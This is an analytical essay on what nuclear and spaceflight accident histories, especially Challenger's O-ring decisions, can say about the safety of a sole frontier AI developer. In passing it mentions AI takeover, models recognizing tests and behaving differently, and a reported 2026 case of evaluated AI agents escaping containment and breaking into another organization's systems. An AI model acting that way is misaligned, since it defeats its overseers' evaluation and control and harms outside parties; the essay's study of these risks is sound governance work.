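# Limits of nuclear and spaceflight precedents for a sole frontier AI developer

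## What is being compared, and how much can the old programs tell us?

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would let only one organization, either in a country or in the whole world, build the most advanced systems. Governments have run other dangerous technologies in roughly this way. NASA had no American competitor in human spaceflight while it flew the space shuttle, and the British state owned the country's first plutonium reactors. Several of these state programs, meaning projects that a government owns or directs and pays for, had serious accidents without pressure from a domestic rival. Skeptics of an AI monopoly cite those accidents as a reason to doubt that it would be careful. Others answer that AI has too little in common with rockets and reactors for the comparison to be useful.

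### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. At present these are large neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. In the first stage, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text or other data, and the developer adjusts the weights slightly after each error. This takes many thousands of specialized chips and lasts weeks or months. In the second stage, people or other AI systems grade the network's answers, or a computer checks whether its code runs and its math is correct. The developer then adjusts the weights to favor the kinds of answers that scored well.

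The finished model is a file of numbers that engineers can copy quickly but interpret only in part. Nobody can yet explain a large network the way an aircraft designer can explain what each spar in a wing is for. Developers therefore find out what a model does largely by trying it. An evaluation tests what the model can do, such as break into a computer network, or how it behaves, such as whether it stops when told to. Deployment means putting the model to work in a public chat service, through paid access for other companies, or inside the developer's own offices.

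Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's aims and behavior match what its developers and users intend. It is separate from capability. Training reinforces whatever graders score highly, which is not always what people wanted, and a very capable system with slightly wrong aims could do more damage than a less capable one. The extreme case is AI takeover, in which people permanently lose control of such systems.

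### Who a sole developer might be

A sole developer is the only organization allowed or able to build frontier AI. It could be a company that is too far ahead for anyone to catch or has exclusive rights from a government. It could also be a national program or an international body owned jointly by several governments. A national program might have no competitor at home but still face one abroad, while an international body could in principle have none anywhere, and that difference matters a lot when choosing precedents.

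No sole developer exists as of December 2026. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, asked AI labs to agree to limit how smart their systems become, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Such an appeal makes sense only if several labs are competing.

The philosopher William MacAskill describes one version in unusual detail in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. He models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite consortium of the 1960s. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries that the chip supply chain depends on, such as the Netherlands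 and Japan. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone, but releasing a model or changing its alignment targets would require a two-thirds majority and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. MacAskill proposes all this tentatively and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

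The American proposal that gets the most attention is vaguer. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved, makes its first recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, so its program might not produce a sole developer. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that Apollo and the Manhattan Project had also been contracts with industry. He has a point, since DuPont built the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford and Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. MacAskill's international project would likewise hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI. The forms of sole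 developer can therefore overlap, with a company doing the engineering and one or more governments funding it.

In October 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three possible paths for AI. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported them, and The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) summarizes them. One is an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would leave several developers in business under common rules. Another is a merger of the main labs, or of their research, into a single consortium like CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the third, one company reaches self-improving AI first and can use the resulting wealth to cut every competitor off from computing chips, or "melt everyone else's GPUs". Altman reportedly favors the inspectorate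 and called the single-company outcome terrible, but two of the three paths end with a sole developer.

### The case for having only one

A lab that spends three extra months on testing gives its competitors three months to catch up. If they are close behind and the race is for a decisive lead, even a cautious lab may decide that it cannot risk the delay. Altman reportedly told the same staff that OpenAI could not lose ground to its rivals. A monopoly would remove that pressure. MacAskill puts most weight on what a developer could do without it. The developer could slow down during an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems rapidly speed up AI research itself, and in the Forethought plan even the power to pause for a few months at a time counts as hugely valuable. It could also hold back the most dangerous uses and more easily protect its weights from theft.

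This is a good argument, and nothing in the shuttle's history refutes it. A monopoly might well remove one source of haste, but it is unclear how much haste, or carelessness of other kinds, would remain.

Centralizing may reduce racing by less than it seems. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an earlier note from the same research group, points out that teams inside a single project can race one another and that regulation could restrain racing between separate companies. Competition also does some good, because rivals scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and may sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. If the companies merged, fewer people outside the project would have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen the lead over China and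 so leave time to pause, or it might prompt China to pool its own. The note very tentatively concludes that centralizing would probably do net harm, mainly because it concentrates power.

MacAskill, by contrast, tentatively favors an international project, but lists as a possible drawback that an incompetent bureaucracy could lead to AI takeover. The history of state programs is more directly relevant to that drawback than to any other.

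### The quarrel over nuclear comparisons

Proposals of this kind take their names, and often their design, from nuclear history, and there is now a literature on whether they should. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. They fall into four groups, on the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between hostile states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The differences between AI and nuclear technology are well recognized in these works. AI is software and hard to detect, it changes fast, private firms dominate it, and no event has produced agreement about its dangers as Hiroshima did for the bomb.

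Hatz's central finding is that such differences harm the analogy less than critics suppose, because most authors are not trying to copy a nuclear institution. They borrow terms for describing strategic competition, draw warnings from past failures, and cite the radical proposals of the 1940s to make similarly radical ones respectable now. The main example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international organization a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. It is the closest thing in nuclear history to an international sole developer. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, so the organization never operated and has no safety record.

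The domestic safety group is the most optimistic of the four. Its lessons come largely from bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversee private companies from outside. That arrangement would be hard to reproduce if the government were the developer. The United States once combined the two roles in the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974.

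Hatz's defense covers using history to suggest things to worry about, but not the stronger claim that sole developers tend to be careless and that an AI monopoly would be careless too. That claim is about causes, so the differences between the technologies matter again.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) says she thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has crowded out dozens of others and is leading policy in the wrong direction. She sees one good use for it, which is to show the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide, more or less alone, to release a model. But a warhead kills directly, whereas a released model does harm through people who misuse it. If Gibbons is right, histories of accidents in plants or on launch pads cover only part of what a sole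 AI developer could get wrong, and we can learn little from them about the decision to release a model to a billion people.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object on other grounds, citing three differences between AI and nuclear technology. First, AI has uses across the economy, while the most consequential use of nuclear technology is a weapon. Second, a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which a cartel of states can withhold, and AI has no equivalent input. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers move them and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, a country either has the bomb or does not, whereas the value of AI increases by degrees.

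They are writing about non-proliferation policy, not the conduct of engineers, and their points don't all apply equally to a sole developer. The lack of a controllable input is mostly a reason to doubt that anyone could keep a monopoly. If they are right about that, a supposed sole developer would always have to worry about rivals, and the case for monopoly is much weaker. The point about degrees affects when a project can be considered finished. The Manhattan Project had a clear end point, but a project whose product gains value with every improvement has no obvious moment at which its sponsor (whoever funds and authorizes it, and can reward or punish its managers) will be satisfied.

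The historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina had made a similar observation some years before in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They argue that the bomb project applied well-understood physics to a sharply defined goal, and that everyone involved knew they had succeeded after the first test explosion. Researchers do not agree on what would count as general intelligence or how to test for it. Another of their five differences is less convincing now. They thought it was very hard to assemble spending on the Manhattan Project's scale, which they put at about $30 billion in today's money, for one peacetime project. By February 2026, participants in a Federation of American Scientists roundtable were comparing less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project with more than $400 billion of current investment in AI data centers, though the AI money comes from several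 private companies. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that participants found the analogy "informative and incomplete", largely because governments ran nuclear development from the start and do not run AI.

### When a lesson transfers

A lesson from an old program transfers to an AI project when the cause of the old outcome is also present in the AI project. Applying this test requires finding what caused the old failure, looking for the same cause in a plausible AI project, and checking whether the means of noticing and correcting the problem would be there too. This test is more useful than asking whether AI is "like" nuclear weapons. Arguments over that question tend to go unresolved because the two are alike in some respects and unlike in others.

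Most technical causes of accidents in the old programs don't apply to AI. The 1957 fire at Windscale, the British plutonium works, began while operators were releasing energy stored in the reactor's graphite, which can't happen in an AI system. But managers had also run the reactor harder to meet demand for more plutonium. That kind of pressure is a more general cause, and a government that wanted results from an AI program by a certain date could create it again.

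Checking what means of correction each project has guards against both underestimating and overestimating the AI project's risk. Before a failed seal destroyed the shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers had inspected scorched seals from earlier flights. If an AI developer had NASA's habits but no comparable evidence of faults to inspect, the shuttle's history would make the AI project look safer than it was. If the developer could instead withdraw a faulty model within the hour and restore the previous version (rollback), that history might make the project look too dangerous, because NASA had no such option seventy seconds into a flight.

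A weakness of the method is that the causes of organizational failure are matters of interpretation, and a cause as vague as "poor communication" is present in every organization. The more precisely an inquiry traced how specific information failed to reach the people making a specific decision, the better its findings support a transfer argument.

### Six programs, almost none without a rival

The table covers the programs cited most often in these arguments, along with the US Navy's reactor program, which deserves more attention.

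| Program | Domestic rival | Foreign rival | Sponsor | Secrecy | Safety record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle, 1981–2011 | None for crewed flight; unmanned rockets competed for satellites | Soviet Union until 1991; Europe's Ariane rocket for satellites | White House and Congress | Low, apart from some military flights | 135 flights; two orbiters lost, 14 dead |
| Apollo, 1961–1972 | None for the Moon landing | Soviet lunar program | White House and Congress | Low | Three dead in a ground fire in 1967; Apollo 13 crew narrowly saved; six landings |
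| Soviet power reactors | A second reactor design within the same state industry | Cold War competition for prestige | Soviet government | High | Core damage at Leningrad in 1975; Chernobyl in 1986 |
| British plutonium piles, 1950–1957 | None | US and Soviet weapons programs | British government | High | Reactor fire in 1957 |
| US nuclear weapons complex | Two competing design laboratories from 1952 | Soviet Union | Atomic Energy Commission, later the Department of Energy | High | No accidental nuclear explosion; bomber crashes, plant fires, worker deaths, heavy contamination |
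| US naval reactors, from the 1950s | None for ship reactors | Soviet submarines | Navy, energy agencies and Congress | High | No known reactor accident; two nuclear submarines lost at sea |

Every program in the table had a foreign rival, so the failures occurred in organizations that were competing for most of their existence. These programs are reasonable precedents for a national AI program closely followed by China or the United States, but poor ones for a world monopoly. The shuttle program after 1991 perhaps comes closest to having no serious competitor anywhere, since the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia had become a partner. NASA still lost Columbia in 2003, though this is only one case.

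Even "no domestic rival" needs qualifying. The American government set up the Livermore laboratory in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos competition in weapons design, and the two have checked and challenged each other ever since. A sole AI developer could likewise set up competing teams internally, though this might bring back some of the racing.

Secrecy and accidents are not closely correlated in the table either. The shuttle and Apollo programs were among the most open engineering projects of their century, and 17 astronauts died in them. The Navy's reactor program was about as secret as the weapons plants and had the same foreign enemy and much the same funders, but its safety record was far better. So monopoly, secrecy and a Cold War sponsor were not enough by themselves to produce a reactor accident. For an AI project, what the Navy did differently matters more than its lack of a rival.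 A count of reactor accidents does, however, leave out the 129 people who died when the Navy's submarine Thresher sank in 1963, because the failure did not begin in the reactor.

### Why accident histories are weak evidence

Six programs are a small sample, and not a random one. People write about the shuttle and Chernobyl because of the disasters. The inquiries are excellent sources, with sworn testimony and internal memoranda that outsiders would not otherwise see, but they exist only where there was a major accident.

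Suppose that twenty organizations grow complacent and two of them have a catastrophe. Investigators will study those two and find complacency in both, and anyone who reads only the inquiries will conclude that complacency nearly always leads to catastrophe, when in this example it did so one time in ten. The inquiries show how often complacency preceded disaster, but judging a future project requires knowing how often disaster follows complacency, which means also studying the eighteen organizations where nothing happened. Almost nobody does this, and in the nuclear field the records are often classified. Hindsight makes the problem worse because, once a seal has failed, every old memo about seals looks like a warning, while the hundreds of memos about parts that held go unread.

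According to Hatz, Toby Ord cautions that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe worry that the early atomic age is a sample of one. Spaceflight has the same problem, since nobody can rerun the 1970s with two competing American shuttle programs and compare their safety.

We can at least look at private firms, which had the same failures. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and throttled back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there had made the same mistake, but it did no harm because the reactor was running at low power. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to send new instructions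 to its customers. The instructions did not go out in time, so a written warning inside the responsible organization never reached the people who needed it, much as in the state programs.

Three Mile Island is a slightly imperfect counterexample to the monopoly theory. American electric utilities in 1979 were regulated local monopolies, so the plant's owner had no competitor for its customers. But the warning stalled at Babcock & Wilcox, which did have competitors, including Westinghouse and General Electric.

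The Boeing 737 MAX is a clearer case. Boeing developed the aircraft in a hurry because Airbus, its fierce rival, was taking orders with the A320neo. Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that production pressure, faulty technical assumptions and concealment from regulators and pilots had all contributed.

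Failures like these also happen without a monopoly, so monopoly cannot be their whole cause. It might still make them more likely by removing critics, or less likely by removing competitive pressure to rush, such as Boeing faced from Airbus. Accident histories are not enough to determine which effect is larger. They are more useful for showing the steps by which an organization with money, talent and good intentions talks itself into an unsafe decision, and an AI project can be checked for each of those steps.

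### Normal accidents, high reliability and Sagan's test

Two schools of research have tried to explain more generally why complex organizations fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied Three Mile Island for the presidential commission on the accident, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce disasters however well people run them, because they have two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee or even follow at the time. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event leads to the next so quickly, with so little slack, that nobody can step in. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. On this view, even a careful monopoly running such a technology would eventually have an accident, so limiting the number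 of developers would not prevent one.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, started from the opposite observation, that some organizations run hazardous technology every day with remarkably few accidents. The group spent time aboard aircraft carriers and among air traffic controllers, and found that they shared several habits. Leaders put safety first and spent money on it. Equipment and people had backups. Authority moved to whoever was closest to the problem, so a junior sailor who saw something wrong on a flight deck could stop the landings. Crews trained constantly and learned from small mistakes. If the group's account, now called high-reliability theory, is right, a sole AI developer could in principle be safe, provided that it built those habits and its sponsor tolerated the cost. Learning from small mistakes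 may be hard, however, because a developer trains new frontier models far less often than a carrier lands aircraft, which it does thousands of times a year, and so has fewer such mistakes to learn from.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the record of the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. He chose it as a hard test for Perrow, because this record should favor high-reliability theory if any does. The arsenal was well funded and run with discipline, its leaders cared intensely about accidents, and no weapon had ever gone off by mistake.

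Declassified files revealed troubling false alarms during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. This triggered the wrong bell at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the field flashing his lights to stop them. A few days later, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida, because operators were running a test tape simulating such an attack when a satellite happened to come over the horizon.

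Of Sagan's examples, the one from Greenland most weakens the case for relying on backups. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule so that, if the radar went silent, commanders could learn whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. In January 1968, a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives detonated without setting off a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed the radar and looked exactly like the attack the bomber was there to rule out. Sagan also found that commands often explained such incidents away instead of learning from them, because admitting a fault invited blame.

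He concluded that the evidence favored Perrow. That is a fair reading, but not the only one possible, because the incidents did occur but people and procedures stopped each of them short of catastrophe. La Porte and Rochlin later objected that they had described how certain organizations manage hazards and had never promised that accidents wouldn't happen.

Which theory fits a frontier AI project depends partly on choices the project has not made yet. Large networks are about as interactively complex as anything people have built, but their coupling is easier to adjust. A model that acts on thousands of outside computers at machine speed leaves no slack, while keeping it in a secure facility for six months of tests leaves plenty. Advocates of a monopoly mainly hope to give a developer the freedom to choose those six months.

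Perrow attributed the most famous disasters, Challenger and Chernobyl, to leaders who had not tried very hard to be safe. He did not count them as normal accidents, the kind his own theory explains. If he is right, the accidents people cite most often against a sole developer were avoidable, and the useful question is why organizations with so much at stake did not try harder.

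## Would a run of successes make a sole AI developer careless?

People can stop trying harder because what they are doing seems to work. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces the loss of two space shuttles to what she calls the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known departure from safety rules because nothing has gone wrong yet.

Each step in the process can seem reasonable to the people who take it. It starts with an anomaly, when equipment does something its designers did not expect but nothing fails. Engineers find a plausible reason why the equipment can tolerate the anomaly, and managers formally accept the risk. When it happens again, they compare it with the last case they accepted instead of with the original design, under which it should not happen at all. If the new case is slightly worse, they extend the limit to include it. After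 enough rounds the anomaly counts as normal, and anyone who wants to stop because of it has to prove that it will cause a failure that has never happened before.

### Four years of damaged seals

Vaughan worked this out from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, published the evidence that year. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between segments, and a layer of putty was supposed to shield them from the hot gas. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected the gas to touch the rings.

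Engineers found a flaw in the design years before the shuttle's first flight. Ignition was supposed to squeeze each joint tighter, but when Thiokol pressurized a booster case with water in 1977, the metal parts bent away from each other and loosened the rings. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. In 1978 and 1979 he also drafted two memos to Marshall's chief engineer for the booster motors. The first warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The commission found no reply to either memo.

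| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of a primary ring in flight, 0.053 inch deep | Left it out of the readiness review for the next flight |
| 1982 | Tests showed that the second ring might not seal once pressure had opened the joint | Reclassified the joint as having no backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Two eroded primary rings on one flight | Accepted erosion as long as it stayed within a calculated maximum of 0.090 inch |
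| January 1985 | Soot behind the primary rings of two segment joints after the coldest launch yet, at 53°F | Called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint that had lost 0.171 inch and never sealed, with erosion of its backup too | Imposed a formal hold on launches in July, then waived it for every flight |
| August 1985 | The whole history of damage, in a briefing to NASA headquarters | Kept flying while Thiokol worked on a repair |

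The limit of 0.090 inch came from a formula. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch cut away had still sealed, so the margin was about 5%. Fourteen months later, a ring lost almost twice the supposed maximum. Managers said the formula applied only to rings that had sealed, and this one never had. A leak test at too low a pressure had let the putty hide a bad seal, so they doubled the test pressure for nozzle joints.

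But the leak test also blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas came through the holes onto the rings. Nozzle joints showed damage on 12% of flights at the lowest test pressure, 56% at the next and 88% at the highest. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, told the commission he knew the test could cause the erosion. Raising the pressure may have been a sensible trade, since it confirmed that each ring could seal, but it also made damage an ordinary result of flying.

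Some Thiokol engineers did object. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president in writing that if the April failure happened again in a segment joint, it could kill a crew. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the repair team's progress with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the seal problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the engineer who wrote the internal request, told the commission he did it "because I was asked to do it." The system listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy said this was a clerical error.

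### The burden of proof moves

Forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to drop into the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. On the evening of January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a telephone conference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida, which the commission reconstructed from testimony. The engineers worried mainly that cold rubber is slow to spring back and fill a gap. In bench tests, an O-ring stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F as the metal moved away, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not recovered after ten minutes at 50°F. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown.

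George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left far more soot, but he couldn't quantify his concern when NASA asked him to.

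Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they realized nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then recommended a launch. The next morning the joints were at about 31°F. The commission traced the loss of the shuttle to the seals between the two lower segments of the right booster.

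Lund told the commission that he had always had to convince Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly. That night he found himself trying to prove that they would not work, and he could not. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, showed that the task was impossible. Five of the boosters' six segment joints held, so a proof that the seals would fail in the cold would have been wrong about those five.

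NASA's own records contained a better argument. The managers had looked only at flights with damaged segment joints, and among those, temperature seemed to make no difference. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison, perhaps because they no longer saw the damage as a problem and so did not look for its cause.

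### What 24 safe flights could prove

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman collected estimates of the odds of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put the odds at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put them at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

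A little arithmetic shows how much the flight record could say about this. Suppose every flight has the same probability *p* of disaster, independent of the others. The chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that the record does not rule out at the usual 95% level, set that chance equal to 0.05 and solve:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 24 flights the upper bound is about 12%, or one disaster in every eight or nine flights. The true risk was surely lower, but the record of safe returns did not rule out 12%. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure from flights alone. At its 1985 rate of nine launches a year, that would take about 33,000 years.

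The shuttle's record also couldn't show whether the managers or the engineers were right. Its 24 straight successes had a 79% chance of happening at the engineers' odds and a nearly 100% chance at the managers', so both groups should have expected them. Over the whole program, 1 in 68 flights ended in the loss of a shuttle.

Managers had tests and engineering analysis as well as a count of flights, but so did the engineers who reported to them, and the engineers estimated a risk a thousand times higher. Feynman also noted that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid rockets had failed in earlier programs. NASA officials set that history aside because those rockets carried no crew, and then cited the good record of crewed flight.

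The flights had not been clean successes. Officials argued that the rings had a safety factor of three, because the erosion on an earlier flight had gone only a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its beams were not supposed to crack. He found the same loosening of standards for the main engines, whose turbine blades had cracked. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a crack as a failure, but NASA came to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had failed.

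### Gamblers or believers?

Feynman compared the decisions to Russian roulette, and the commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time." Vaughan thinks this misreads the people involved. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she too suspected misconduct at first, and chose the case because NASA seemed to have broken its own rules. In the National Archives she found that engineers and managers had followed those rules. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that analysis of the damage and the success of later missions had convinced them it was safe to fly.

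The evidence was also less clear at the time than it looks now. Vaughan describes some signals as mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Others were weak, such as damage after a record cold spell in Florida that seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually the signals became routine, and with damage on flight after flight, the shuttle seemed to be behaving as predicted.

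Vaughan's account explains things that the gambling story can't, such as why even Boisjoly had been comfortable flying in normal temperatures. It explains the last year before the accident less well, when a ring failed in a way the formula had not allowed for and Mulloy repeatedly waived his own hold on launches. Some of that looks like people protecting a schedule. For a sole AI developer, though, Vaughan's account is more worrying, because replacing reckless managers with conscientious ones would not prevent the kind of failure she describes.

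### Why the inference is weaker for AI

A frontier model may hold a hundred million conversations in a month, but that is still only one month of experience. An AI developer that counts each conversation toward *n* might think it has far more evidence of safety than it does. If none of the month's conversations ends in disaster, the upper bound on the risk is 3 in 100 million per conversation. At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster among the next month's hundred million conversations is 95%. After a full year without a disaster, the upper bound for the next month would still be about 22%.

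Even that year counts only for the same model in the same kind of use. The shuttle flew essentially one design, whereas a developer replaces its frontier model every few months with one that has different weights and greater abilities. Each replacement restarts the count. If we treat ten generations without a disaster as ten trials of the same thing, the upper bound on the chance that the eleventh causes one is 26%. That assumption is probably too generous, since the early models may have done no great harm only because they weren't capable of it.

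Tests before release add to the evidence, but deployment puts a model in situations its testers did not think of, and a model may also recognize a test and behave differently. NASA had a simple version of this problem. Thiokol fired its test motors horizontally, after technicians had smoothed the putty by hand, while the boosters that flew stood upright with the putty as the assembly crew had left it.

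### The pattern in today's AI companies

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies already have the conditions for this kind of drift. From Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX they take four mechanisms:

- **Production pressure.** Companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China, so a safety test that could delay a release looks like an obstacle. As at NASA, the people urging caution have to make the case.
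- **False assurance from prior success.** Developers treat good scores on standard tests, and releases that went smoothly, as evidence of safety. Each such release makes it harder to argue for stricter rules for the next model.
- **Structural secrecy.** Safety teams, product teams and executives work apart with different incentives, so a finding may never reach the person who decides on a release.
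- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing's employees did certification work for the aviation regulator.

The second bears most directly on complacency, but the paper offers less evidence on it than it could. It shows that developers rely on tests that can miss bad behavior, but it does not document a developer accepting one anomaly and then a slightly worse one, as the commission did for the seals. It does cite an anomaly from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their containment and broke into another organization's live systems. We could learn a good deal about complacency from whether developers treat the next such escape as an emergency or as a familiar nuisance.

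Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of their argument. Researchers' resignations and changes to safety policies are consistent with normalization, but they are equally consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions, so they do not prove normalization. The paper also does not distinguish between companies and states, which is a serious gap when considering a sole developer, since a government might own or fund it. AI developers are much more aware of these risks than NASA was. They employ large safety teams and publish research on how their own systems could go wrong.

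That awareness helps, but NASA's experience suggests it may not help much. By 2003 the agency had the Rogers report and Vaughan's book about its mistakes with Challenger, and it still lost Columbia after years of accepting damage from falling foam.

### What a developer loses with its rivals

A monopoly would remove the commercial part of the production pressure, although a sponsor can also apply pressure. It would not reduce false assurance, and it would remove two things that help to correct that assurance.

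NASA could draw on another program's experience, because the Air Force's Titan III rocket used a joint similar to the shuttle's, with a single O-ring. In 1982 Thiokol cited the Titan's success to justify flying without a reliable backup seal. But the Titan's designers had relied mainly on tightly fitting insulation to hold back the gas, while the shuttle's rings took the full force of it. In March 1984 George Morefield, the chief engineer of another booster contractor, wrote to Mulloy at NASA that the Titan had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure, but that he thought the shuttle's were more likely to fail. He recommended a panel to study the putty. So another program's record can mislead people who want reassurance, and it took someone who knew both rockets to see the difference. If only one organization in the world built frontier AI, hardly anyone would be able to make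 that kind of comparison.

If five developers each made 24 releases without a failure, they would have 120 between them. If their systems were similar enough to pool the results, the upper bound on the failure rate would fall from 12% to about 2.5%, but they would also have taken the risk 120 times. The extra evidence is well worth that risk when failures are survivable, as in aviation, where airlines learn from each other's crashes. It is nowhere near worth it if a single failure could mean losing control of AI for good.

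A monopoly would also end the outside scrutiny from rivals that Forethought values. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models and published the results. A sole developer could only imitate this with an internal team that answers to the same leadership. Even a potential rival can give a company a good reason to fix a problem quickly. Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the seal problem soon, but Thiokol still did not move fast enough.

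A developer with no rivals can stop to investigate a strange result without being overtaken, as advocates of a monopoly can point out, but it first has to think the result is worth investigating. According to Vaughan, NASA always halted flights for a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but not for ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The commission judged that the August 1985 briefing alone gave headquarters enough reason to fix the seals before flying again. NASA was able to stop, since no other American agency was waiting to launch astronauts in its place, and it grounded the shuttle for 32 months after the accident. Forethought adds that a national project might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment if its founders had justified it as a way to beat China.

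### How anyone could tell

Barkett and colleagues propose distinguishing learning from normalization by comparing the timing of a company's safety policy revisions with outside events. Revisions should follow new safety information if the company is learning, but if it is drifting, they should follow competitors' moves and their wording should become more permissive over time.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, is an obvious case to test. The company rewrote it in February 2026 and presented the new version as the product of more than two years of experience with the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave Time magazine a different reason, saying it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise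 to pause dangerous AI development*). The governance institute GovAI had already found, in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, that some companies' policies allow weaker protections once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

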